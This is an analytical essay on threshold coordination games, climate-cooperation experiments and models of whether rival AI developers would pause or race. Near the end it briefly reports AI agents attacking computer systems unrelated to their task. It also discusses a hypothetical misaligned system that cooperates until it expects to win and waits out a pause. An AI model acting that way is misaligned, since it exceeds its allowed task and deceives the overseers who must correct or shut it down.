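Suppose there are ten players, each unit contributed costs the contributor c = 1 and returns b = 0.1 to every player, and each player loses 15 if contributions total less than 100. Each player's equal share is 10 units. If the others contribute their shares, a player who cuts to zero saves 9 (10 in cost minus 1 in forgone benefit) but loses 15, ending up 6 worse off. With these numbers, the group's total return on a unit equals its cost, so the only reason to contribute is to avoid the loss.

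It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. A player acting alone would have to provide all 100 units, taking a net loss of 90 to avoid a loss of 15. The table shows one player's result in each case.

| | Nine others contribute 10 each | Nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Player contributes 10 | 0 | −24 |
| Player contributes nothing | −6 | −15 |

Each player does best by doing what the others do, so this is a coordination game. Everyone prefers the outcome in which all contribute, but if players expect the group to fail, they won't contribute and it will fail.

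Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, derived this result for climate agreements, using a model in which each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. If the loss is large enough, he writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Countries still have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for, but they can do that through a treaty that needs no penalties.

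A catastrophe can be worth avoiding and still be too small to make cooperation self-enforcing. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must each cut 30 units to stay clear of the threshold. Collectively, they should do so if each would lose at least 50 in the catastrophe, but no country has its own reason to stick to its share unless it would lose at least 420.5. The two figures differ because cuts also reduce gradual climate change, which benefits all 20 countries, and a country deciding for itself counts only its own benefit. If cuts only prevented the catastrophe, the figures would be the same. For losses between them, avoiding catastrophe is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett finds that no treaty can sustain it in this example.

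### The first experiment

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a threshold game with students in 2008. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews such experiments and describes the design. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They saw everyone's contributions after each round but could not communicate. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it, with a probability that varied between treatments.

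The fair share was €20. The middle columns below are calculated from the rules, and the last gives the results.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Player keeps, if all pay €20 | Player expects to keep, if they pay nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that people must see a high risk before they will cooperate. The payoffs explain much of this pattern. At a 10 percent risk, players did better on average if everyone gave up on meeting the threshold, and at 50 percent they did equally well either way. Only the 90 percent treatment tested whether people can avoid a catastrophe that is clearly worth avoiding. Half of those groups failed, though they came close.

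Barrett thinks the players failed mainly because they couldn't talk. He considers what would happen if they could sign a treaty requiring each to contribute €20. If one player withdraws, the other five can lower their combined contribution from €100 to €84. The sixth must then choose between paying the missing €36 and accepting a 90 percent chance of losing €40. Either way, the sixth player can expect to end up with €4, instead of the €20 from staying in. The other five keep €23.20 each if the sixth pays. A player therefore loses by withdrawing, provided the other five can commit to contributing no more than €84. Barrett defends that assumption by pointing to the legal principle that treaties bind their members.

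Later experiments support him on communication. In one that Hurlstone and colleagues review, the chance of loss was 50 percent and some groups could announce non-binding pledges. Pledges raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent when players started equal, and from 20 to 60 percent when they started unequal. Hurlstone, White and Newell used nearly the same game as Milinski's in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, but let players propose a group target and pledge contributions in the first and sixth rounds. When the threshold was known, nine groups out of ten reached it.

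### What players need to know

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether it matters more to know where the threshold is or how bad it would be to cross it. The experiment assigned 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to four treatments of 100 each, in groups of ten. The instructions didn't mention the climate. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

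Every player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. In the basic treatment, all players lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Players first made a nonbinding proposal for the group total and a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution, and then all chose their contributions at the same time.

A fair share of 15 chips cost €6, because five had to be expensive ones, and returned €0.75 to the buyer. A player who contributed nothing would therefore save €5.25 and lose €15, so the theory predicts that groups will succeed. In the other treatments, a computerised spinning wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after the players had contributed. All values in a range were equally likely.

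| Threshold | Loss per player | Mean proposal for the group | Total pledged (mean) | Chips contributed (mean) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The two failures each came from one person who gave far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, players proposed and pledged more but contributed about half as much, because one player giving less now raised the chance of disaster only slightly. Even then, only about 30 percent acted purely selfishly and gave nothing. Slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

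Four of the twenty groups with an unknown threshold contributed more than 100 chips and so had some chance of escaping, at best 20 percent. All four lost when the wheel was spun. Hurlstone and colleagues' review reports success rates of 10 and 30 percent for these treatments, but those are the shares of groups that had any chance of escaping.

The experiment tested uncertainty about the size of the loss only with losses large enough to make cheating a mistake. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was almost twice what a player could save by contributing nothing, and the players knew this. In theory, uncertainty about the loss makes no difference to players who care only about averages, but the experiment doesn't show whether this holds when the range includes losses too small to deter anyone.

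Barrett's real-world example of a known threshold with an unknown impact is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the deadline, but not how bad the failures would be. Organisations fixed their systems and little went wrong, though Barrett notes that we'll never know whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the fears were exaggerated. The case is also a weak test of cooperation, because an organisation that repaired its computers was mainly protecting itself.

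### How much the result can bear

The result depends on everyone knowing where the threshold is. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the threshold, and players have no reason to doubt it. Countries have to rely on scientists who give ranges, and a government that dislikes the cost can argue that the threshold lies at the far end of the range.

The loss must also be large compared with what a player saves by cheating, and in practice it may need to be well above the minimum. The condition X ≥ (c − b)q assumes that a player is certain the others will contribute. In the ten-player example, suppose each of the other nine contributes with probability r, independently. Contributing costs a player a net 9 and prevents a loss of 15 only if all nine others contribute, so it is worthwhile only if 15r⁹ is at least 9, which requires r to be at least 94.5 percent. If the loss were 60, 81 percent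 would be enough.

Another experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues also review, fits this reasoning. Groups of six again had to collect €120 without communicating, and failure brought a 90 percent chance of losing a separate endowment. Rich players had an endowment of €60, so their expected loss was €54, far more than the €20 each had to contribute if they split the target equally. All the rich groups succeeded. Poor players had an endowment of €30, so their expected loss was €27, still more than €20, but every poor group failed. Each poor player had only €20 to contribute, exactly an equal share, so nobody could make up for another player's shortfall.

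Visible contributions help because they give players confidence that others will contribute. A hidden cut triggers the same loss as an open one, so secrecy doesn't make cheating worthwhile. But players who can't see what others are doing may fear that somebody has already cut, and then have no reason to contribute themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw only pledges before they contributed, and that was usually enough. About a third of those with a known threshold said they chose their contribution partly to insure against others falling short.

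Players who are immune to the loss have no reason to contribute, but the others can sometimes make up the shortfall. If three of the ten players in the worked example were immune, the remaining seven would each have to contribute 14.3. Cutting to zero would save each of them 12.9, which is less than the loss of 15. If five were immune, the other five would each have to contribute 20. Cutting to zero would then save 18, which is more than the loss, so cooperation would collapse.

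In experiments, unequal risk reduces cooperation most when the richer players are the least at risk. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game with two rich players, who had €80 each, and four poor players, who had €20 each. When the rich faced the higher chance of loss, 75 percent of groups reached the threshold, compared with only 13 percent when the poor faced it. Groups whose players had equal money and equal risk succeeded 88 percent of the time.

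### From students to states

Most of the differences between governments and the students make cooperation harder. One difference is that there are many more governments. If the worked example had 100 players with the same share and the same loss, each would need to be 99.5 percent confident that each of the others would contribute. A few large countries could ease this problem by providing most of the total, but they would then contribute far more than an equal share.

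Equal shares are also a less obvious solution for countries than for players in an experiment. In Barrett and Dannenberg's two treatments with a known threshold, at least half the players contributed exactly 15 chips, an equal share. Countries, however, differ in wealth and past emissions, so they can all want to avoid the threshold and still disagree about who owes what. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the pledges countries made before the 2015 Paris Agreement used no common measure, which made it hard to tell whether anyone was offering a fair share.

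The loss may also fall on somebody else. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes another version of the game, in which each player started with €40 and could receive a further €45 if the group reached its target. Hurlstone and colleagues report that 70 percent of groups succeeded when players would get the bonus the next day, 36 percent when they had to wait seven weeks, and none when the money would instead go towards planting trees, which would mainly benefit future generations. A government that expects a catastrophe long after it leaves office may be in much the same position. This would be less of a problem if the catastrophe were expected within a few years.

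Climate diplomacy so far looks more like the treatments with an unknown threshold. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments named a limit of 2°C and then made pledges too small to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg think uncertainty about the true threshold explains why countries agreed on a goal but acted as if they didn't believe in it. Simpler explanations would also fit the facts, such as governments' fear of losing elections over energy prices.

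If the natural penalty isn't clear enough, countries can create one. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, restricts members' trade in the controlled substances with non-members. In the game, the lost trade takes the place of X. Once enough countries have joined, each remaining country loses more by staying out than it saves, so joining is in its own interest. Because the members choose the penalty, they don't need to know where a natural threshold lies. But unlike a natural catastrophe, this penalty deters countries only if the members are willing to impose it.

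## Does an unknown threshold differ from a smoothly rising risk?

A known threshold can give rivals a selfish reason to cooperate, but nobody knows where a threshold for AI might lie, or whether one exists. To someone deciding how far to increase capability, a threshold at an unknown point can look exactly like a smoothly rising risk. The two still differ in what people can conclude from having avoided disaster so far, and in what happens if they stop increasing capability.

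### One curve, two explanations

Suppose that crossing a threshold causes a loss of X, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 on some scale of capability. A developer that goes from 0 to 30 has a 30 percent chance of crossing it, so its expected loss is 0.3X. If it goes to 60, its expected loss is 0.6X. In general, if F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x, the expected loss from going to x is X × F(x). The actual loss jumps from 0 to X at the threshold, but the expected loss here rises in a straight line. A risk known to rise by one percentage point per point of capability would give the same line.

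Different beliefs about where the threshold lies produce different curves. The wide logistic curve in the first section could describe a danger that rises gradually, or the beliefs of someone who is sure there is a sharp threshold somewhere around 50 but doesn't know exactly where.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can bear

Take the earlier game in which each of ten players pays c = 1 for a unit of restraint, every unit returns b = 0.1 to everyone, and each player loses X = 15 if the total falls short of 100. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width W centred on 100. Within that range, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, so it is worth b + X/W to the player who supplies it. If the others contribute their shares of the amount needed to reach the top of the range, a player has reason to do the same only if

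X/W ≥ c − b

With these numbers, W can be at most 15/0.9, or about 16.7. For narrow ranges, the condition for a known threshold, X ≥ (c − b)q, must also hold, and it does here.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Cost of one more unit | Value to the player who supplies it | Value to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–105 | 10 | 1 | 1.60 | 16.0 |
| 92–108 | 16 | 1 | 1.04 | 10.4 |
| 90–110 | 20 | 1 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
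| 50–150 | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

In the last two rows, each unit still brings the group far more than it costs, but the player who supplies it loses. Widening the range from 16 to 20 therefore turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The same arithmetic applies to a danger with no threshold. If everyone knew that each player's loss would shrink steadily from 15 to zero as contributions rose from 95 to 105, one more unit in that range would save each player 1.5, as in the first row. A gradual change in risk can therefore support cooperation as a known threshold does, if it is steep and players know where it occurs, but a threshold that could be anywhere in a wide range cannot.

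Cooperation can survive a wider range of possible thresholds when the potential loss is larger. If each player stood to lose 90 instead of 15, it could survive a range of 100. A government or company that expected to lose everything might therefore hold back even if it were very unsure where the threshold lay, provided it believed that its own restraint made a real difference to the risk.

Cooperation can also be partial. If beliefs about the threshold follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 4, players have reason to contribute until their total contribution reaches about 104. Beyond that, another unit lowers the risk too little to be worthwhile for the player who contributes it, even though there is still a 16 percent chance that the threshold is higher.

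### Testing the dividing line

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether people's behaviour changes at the predicted width. They used the poker-chip game from their 2012 experiment, keeping two of its four treatments and adding three new ones. The 500 students played in groups of ten, with 100 students per treatment. Each chip returned €0.05 to everyone, and the chips needed to reach the threshold cost €1 each, so the predicted width was 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

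| Possible thresholds | Width | Chips contributed (mean) | Groups certain to avoid the loss, or that did so | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 treatment, the other six groups still had between a 30 and an 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. These players also had a harder problem than those with a threshold of exactly 150, because ten people cannot split 155 whole chips equally. Some had to give 16 while others gave 15. In the 140–160 treatment, no group had any chance of avoiding the loss. The most generous group contributed 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

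The results strongly support a change somewhere between widths of 10 and 20, though they can't show that it happens at 15.8. Beyond the dividing line, these students contributed between 51 and 78 percent of the chips needed for a known threshold of 150, whereas the theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing. Contributions also continued to fall as the range widened, which the theory doesn't predict.

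Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it narrows the range enough. Narrowing it from 100 to 20 raised contributions by half, but every group still failed. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warning signs of a tipping point may arrive too late to act on.

### "Gradual" and "dangerous" change

If an uncertain threshold and a gradual harm both leave people in a prisoner's dilemma, selfish players should behave the same in both. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, tested this by adding a treatment with no threshold, in which each chip contributed returned €0.05 to every player but prevented no catastrophe. They compared it with treatments where the threshold was 150 chips or somewhere between 100 and 200.

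Groups contributed 49 chips on average with no threshold, 77 with the uncertain one and 151 with the known one. Thirty percent of players facing the uncertain threshold gave nothing, compared with 42 percent of those facing no threshold, and a quarter of the players facing the uncertain threshold bought some of the expensive chips. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that warnings about "dangerous" climate change have probably led countries to cut emissions somewhat more than they otherwise would, but not enough to avoid crossing the threshold.

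The two treatments differ in the stakes as well as the shape of the risk. Full cooperation was worth €4 more per player than no cooperation when there was no threshold, and €14 more when the threshold was uncertain. Players may have given more simply because they had more to lose. Isolating the effect of the shape would require another treatment in which everyone knew that the €15 loss would shrink by €0.15 per chip between 100 and 200. The expected payoffs would then match those of the uncertain threshold, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from how people think about sudden and gradual changes in loss.

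### When even the odds are unknown

Players in these experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but developers and governments have no agreed odds for AI. Economists call uncertainty without known odds "ambiguity". *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested its effect on 180 students in groups of six.

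As in Milinski's game, each player had €40 and there were ten rounds of contributions. Unlike in Milinski's, players could propose a target for the group, and everyone in a group that fell short of the threshold was certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money. One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. A second knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the third, the experimenters had a student in another room distribute 52 balls among the same 13 values, without telling the student why. A ball drawn from this mix set the threshold, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

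| | Threshold of €120 | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest | €120–126 | €58–122 | €26–118 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Groups were still cooperating, at least on average, when contributions fell from €121 to €101. With known odds, a group maximised its expected earnings by contributing €100, which gave it a 46 percent chance of success. Contributing more would have left the players with little money to protect. Purely selfish players would have contributed no more than €40 between them.

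The further drop to €83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because contributions varied a lot between groups and the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for each group's first proposals and first-round contributions.

A clearer result is that when the odds were unknown, players' first-round contributions predicted what they would later give, but the targets they proposed did not. The group that gave €6 in the first round ended with €26, and the one that started with €14 reached €118. Forty percent of players with unknown odds said they had cut back because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those with a known threshold. Groups with generous members would tend to start high and stay high anyway, so this doesn't prove that a good start causes later cooperation. But it suggests that an AI developer hoping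 for restraint from its rivals might persuade them better by making a sacrifice first than by announcing a target.

### What survival shows

An unknown threshold and a known, smoothly rising risk can have the same expected loss before any developer increases capability, but not afterward. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes harm immediately, a developer that has reached a capability level of 60 without disaster knows that the threshold is above 60.

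Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, build this kind of learning into a climate model, where a policymaker finds out about a threshold by observing how the system responds. For a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere up to some limit, Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, give the chance of crossing it in the next step as

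(next level − highest level so far) / (upper limit − highest level so far)

With an upper limit of 100, moving from 60 to 70 carries a risk of 10/40, or 25 percent. That risk is the same whether the move takes a month or ten years. Staying at 60 carries no risk, however long one stays, and neither does dropping to 50 and returning to 60.

Each successful step makes the next one riskier, because fewer possible locations for the threshold remain. Going from 70 to 80 carries a 33 percent risk, from 80 to 90 a 50 percent risk, and from 90 to 100 certain disaster. But this pattern depends on being sure that the threshold exists. If there were initially a 50 percent chance of no threshold, moving from 60 to 70 would carry only a 7 percent risk, and even the last step, from 90 to 100, would carry only 9 percent. Reaching 60 safely would also have raised the chance that there is no threshold from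 50 to 71 percent. Two people can therefore disagree, from the same safe record, about whether the next step is more dangerous than the one before.

With a continuing hazard, by contrast, risk accumulates even if capability stays fixed. Suppose running systems at level 60 carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Staying at that level for ten years carries a risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If people already know the hazard, surviving those ten years teaches them nothing about it, and the next ten carry another 18 percent risk. If they don't know the hazard, survival is evidence that it is low, but not proof. Someone who initially thought zero and 10 percent a year were equally likely would still give the higher figure a 26 percent chance after ten years without a catastrophe.

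Liski and Salanié (2026) point out in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* that economists use a hazard rate to model both unknown thresholds and smoothly rising risks. This makes the models look interchangeable, but with an unknown threshold, the rate applies only while people are going beyond the highest level they have ever reached. Once they stop or retreat, nothing they do can change whether they have already crossed the threshold.

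### When the harm comes late

Surviving at a capability level shows that the level is safe only if crossing the threshold would have caused disaster immediately. Liski and Salanié compare the problem to skating on thin ice. The first crack means that the skater has gone too far, but the ice may hold for a while before it breaks. The crack corresponds to crossing the threshold, which nobody in their model can observe. One of their examples is Greenland's ice sheet, which may already have passed its threshold without anyone being able to tell.

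They call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet, the "legacy of the past". In a simple case, society moves to a new level in one step, with a probability F of crossing the threshold. If the delay before the harm follows an exponential distribution with an average of m years, then after t quiet years

legacy = F·e^(−t/m) / (1 − F + F·e^(−t/m))

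The table assumes an average delay of five years and F = 0.6, the value for a jump from 0 to 60 on the 100-point scale. The last three columns give the chance of catastrophe in the coming year if nobody goes any further up the scale.

| Quiet years at level 60 | Legacy with delay | Threshold, harm at once | Threshold, delayed harm | Continuing 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 11% | 2% |
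| 5 | 36% | 0 | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 17% | 0 | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 3% | 0 | 0.5% | 2% |

If harm is delayed, some risk remains after stopping, but it falls as years pass without harm. The risk is higher than under the continuing hazard for about the first ten years, and much lower later.

The legacy also depends on how fast society reached its current level. If society had climbed to 60 at one point a year, most of the harm from lower thresholds would already have appeared, and the legacy on arrival would be 11 percent instead of 60. Fast progress in AI leaves a larger legacy. If developers release a stronger model every six months and harm takes five years on average to appear, ten generations of models will come out in that time, so a clean record for the latest model is very weak evidence that it is safe.

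The best response to a high legacy depends on whether retreating would limit the damage. If it would not, Liski and Salanié find that a higher legacy justifies going further, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. If retreating would help, the best policy can be to cut back sharply, wait while the legacy falls, and then resume, eventually reaching or passing the old level. They illustrate this with a lockdown that protects hospitals from a possible collapse.

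The fatalistic result may not apply well to AI, because in the model people can make a catastrophe they have triggered less severe but cannot prevent it. Developers who found a dangerous flaw in a deployed AI system might be able to fix the flaw or withdraw the system before it caused any harm. This would give them a reason to pause and check for flaws even if they thought they had probably passed the threshold.

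### What a pause in AI development would do

If AI has a fixed threshold and harm follows at once, a pause would end the risk immediately, and developers would have no reason to withdraw existing models. The pause would have to cover more than training, since giving an existing model new tools or access could also cross the threshold. When developers resumed, the step from 60 to 70 would still carry a 25 percent risk unless they had used the pause to locate the threshold or raise it through safety work.

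A pause does not end a continuing hazard, which is the state hazard described earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a pause remains dangerous until safety catches up with the most capable AI. How much a pause helps depends on the pace of safety research. If that research halved a 2 percent yearly hazard every two years, the risk over ten years would be 5 to 6 percent instead of 18. But competition makes developers demand a larger cut in hazard before they accept a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that, if racing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a lab in the race accepts a month's delay only for a hazard cut of 8.3 percent a month. That is 33 times the cut that would justify the delay under a common rule.

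AI could also combine the two. Guillouet and Martimort model an unknown tipping point beyond which a catastrophe becomes more likely per unit of time. Pausing just before that point would prevent the extra risk, but it would remain if the pause began just after. For some time, both pauses would look the same, with no catastrophe.

When harm is delayed, the length of a pause matters. In the example with a five-year average delay, fifteen years without a catastrophe would reduce the risk left by earlier development from 60 to 7 percent, but one such year would reduce it only to 55 percent. A catastrophe early in a pause would not show that pausing had been a mistake, since something developers did before the pause would probably have caused it.

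Even this slow reassurance depends on the assumption that the delay starts when the threshold is crossed and isn't affected by what anyone does afterwards. A misaligned system like the one Bostrom describes, which cooperates until it expects to win, might wait for the pause to end. Years without a catastrophe would then be poor evidence of safety, and developers could reduce the risk only by examining the system, correcting it or shutting it down.

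## What shape of risk would lead rival AI developers to hold back?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They said each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and then global coordination. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind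 publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Agreeing in public costs little. Whether the companies would really slow down depends on what each stands to gain or lose.

### Two firms and a moving safety level

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from the same month, studies when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can see the other's progress. The safety level rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. As in the first section, the hazard rate is zero until the more capable firm passes the safety level, and λ₀ + φ(D) once that firm is a distance D above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

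Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability A′, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βA′)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Firms at the safety level can pace, meaning they advance at speed g and never face any risk. A firm that paces alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both firms pace, each recovers (1 − g)β because its rival has also slowed down, so each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β). These two losses are the cutoffs that determine how the firms behave.

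Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing forever, starting from the safety level, worth exactly as much as it is under the actual hazard. In symbols,

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, and R is the expected value of racing together forever, divided by current profit. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the safety level, the effective hazard simply equals it.

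If α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

When the effective hazard is below 0.5, either firm would do better by breaking an agreement to pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, much as in the coordination game with a known threshold. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately, so it races.

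Above 1, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. It alone determines whether anyone is above the safety level, so holding back removes the risk until the rival catches up. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot remove the risk by slowing down.

Even when risk is high, the leader keeps racing if safety is too far behind capability, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Pacing may therefore be easier to start before AI has gone far beyond what people can make safe.

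The upper cutoff is hard to meet in practice. Suppose racing for a year instead of pacing would double a company's profit. With a constant hazard, the company would slow down alone only if racing carried more than a 50 percent chance of disaster that year. If racing would raise its profit by 10 percent, a 9 percent chance would be enough. These figures are so high partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily.

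### Restraint without a jump

Pacing can be an equilibrium even if the hazard does not jump at the safety level. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, λ₀ is zero and the hazard rises in proportion to the distance past the safety level, by about 6.4 per unit. The first small step past that level adds almost no danger, but pacing is still an equilibrium because racing firms would keep going to where the danger is high.

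With the same values of α, β, g and r, their formula makes racing the only equilibrium if the slope is below about 2.9, and rules it out as an equilibrium if the slope is above about 7.5. A perfectly gradual risk can therefore prevent a permanent race, while a sudden jump to a constant hazard of 0.3 leaves racing as the only equilibrium. For these firms, how dangerous racing becomes matters more than how suddenly the danger begins.

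The model keeps one feature of a threshold, a known zone of zero risk. If even pacing carried some background hazard, equal at every level of capability, firms would value the future less, as if the discount rate r were higher. Since r doesn't appear in either cutoff, the cutoffs would stay the same as long as the extra hazard above the safety level were constant. If that extra hazard rose with distance above the safety level, racing would become somewhat more attractive, because impatient firms give less weight to dangers they would meet later.

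Firms would find it harder to hold back if risk rose smoothly from the start, with no safety level. They could still gain by holding back together, but no level of capability would stand out as the place to stop. A firm with cautious customers might prefer to stop at a lower level than a firm with investors to satisfy. They would have to negotiate a limit, which in the model is set by the safety level.

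*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race without a safe zone, using the takeoff scenario from the first section. Three racing companies take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. If only one company followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only part of the way to that pace. The model's contest for profits is calibrated to make companies race at the assumed speed, so these results show how much a common rule could help, but they can't show whether real companies would race without one.

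Uncertainty about where danger begins can also lead firms to race instead of pacing themselves. In the first example, the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the safety level. If the firms think there is a 50 percent chance that danger begins exactly where they are, and a 50 percent chance that it begins too far away for them ever to reach, racing is worth 0.34 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, or 0.42 on average. That is more than the 0.40 from pacing, so both firms would race. If the hazard beyond the boundary were 3 instead of 0.9, racing would be worth only 0.35 on average, which is less than pacing. A greater danger can therefore keep firms pacing despite some uncertainty about where it starts, just as a larger loss can sustain cooperation when the range of possible thresholds is wider.

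### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a new model becomes visible, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that races secretly can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Secrecy is therefore more tempting here than in the poker-chip game, where hiding a shortfall gave nobody a lasting advantage.

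Firms won't pace if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can pace if it is above the upper cutoff, whatever the length of the lag. In between, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. In the running example, with a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down once a firm could hide a lead that raised its profit by more than about 9 percent. With a hazard of 0.9, that limit rises to about 84 percent.

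This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which he committed Anthropic to without waiting for its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh likewise suggest that an evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking internal research. But the evaluators would have to tell rivals how capable the hidden models were. Confirming that a company followed its own safety procedures would not be enough.

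### Governments that can only race or pause

Companies may follow governments, which are less likely to adjust their speed from moment to moment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses can still win later, and its victory is certain to be safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both.

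A safe win is worth 1, and C is the cost of catastrophe on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, so a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. The last two variables are the leading state's head start and σ, the uncertainty about the outcome. Depending on these values, the game has one of four results:

- Both states pause whatever the other does, because catastrophe would be so costly.
- Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
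- Each state will pause if the other does, so the result depends on trust.
- The leader pauses, but the state behind races to overtake it.

For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these boundaries:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
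| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two boundaries, the result depends on trust. Greater uncertainty or a smaller prize for winning makes a pause possible even when a catastrophe would be much less harmful. An uneven race can be more troublesome because only one state may pause. For example, if C is 2 under the first row's conditions and one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, that state will pause and the other will race.

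Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Their equations fit this description poorly, because one of the two states always wins. In effect, σ measures how much luck affects which state wins, and the more luck matters, the less cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning. If superintelligence might be impossible, and the states' choices did not affect their payoffs in that case, the chance of impossibility would reduce the expected benefit and harm of racing by the same proportion, so the boundaries in the table would not move.

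Whether uncertainty favours restraint depends on what is uncertain. A government that doubts racing will bring victory has less reason to race, but if it is unsure where danger begins, and so doubts that the next step is dangerous, it has less reason to stop.

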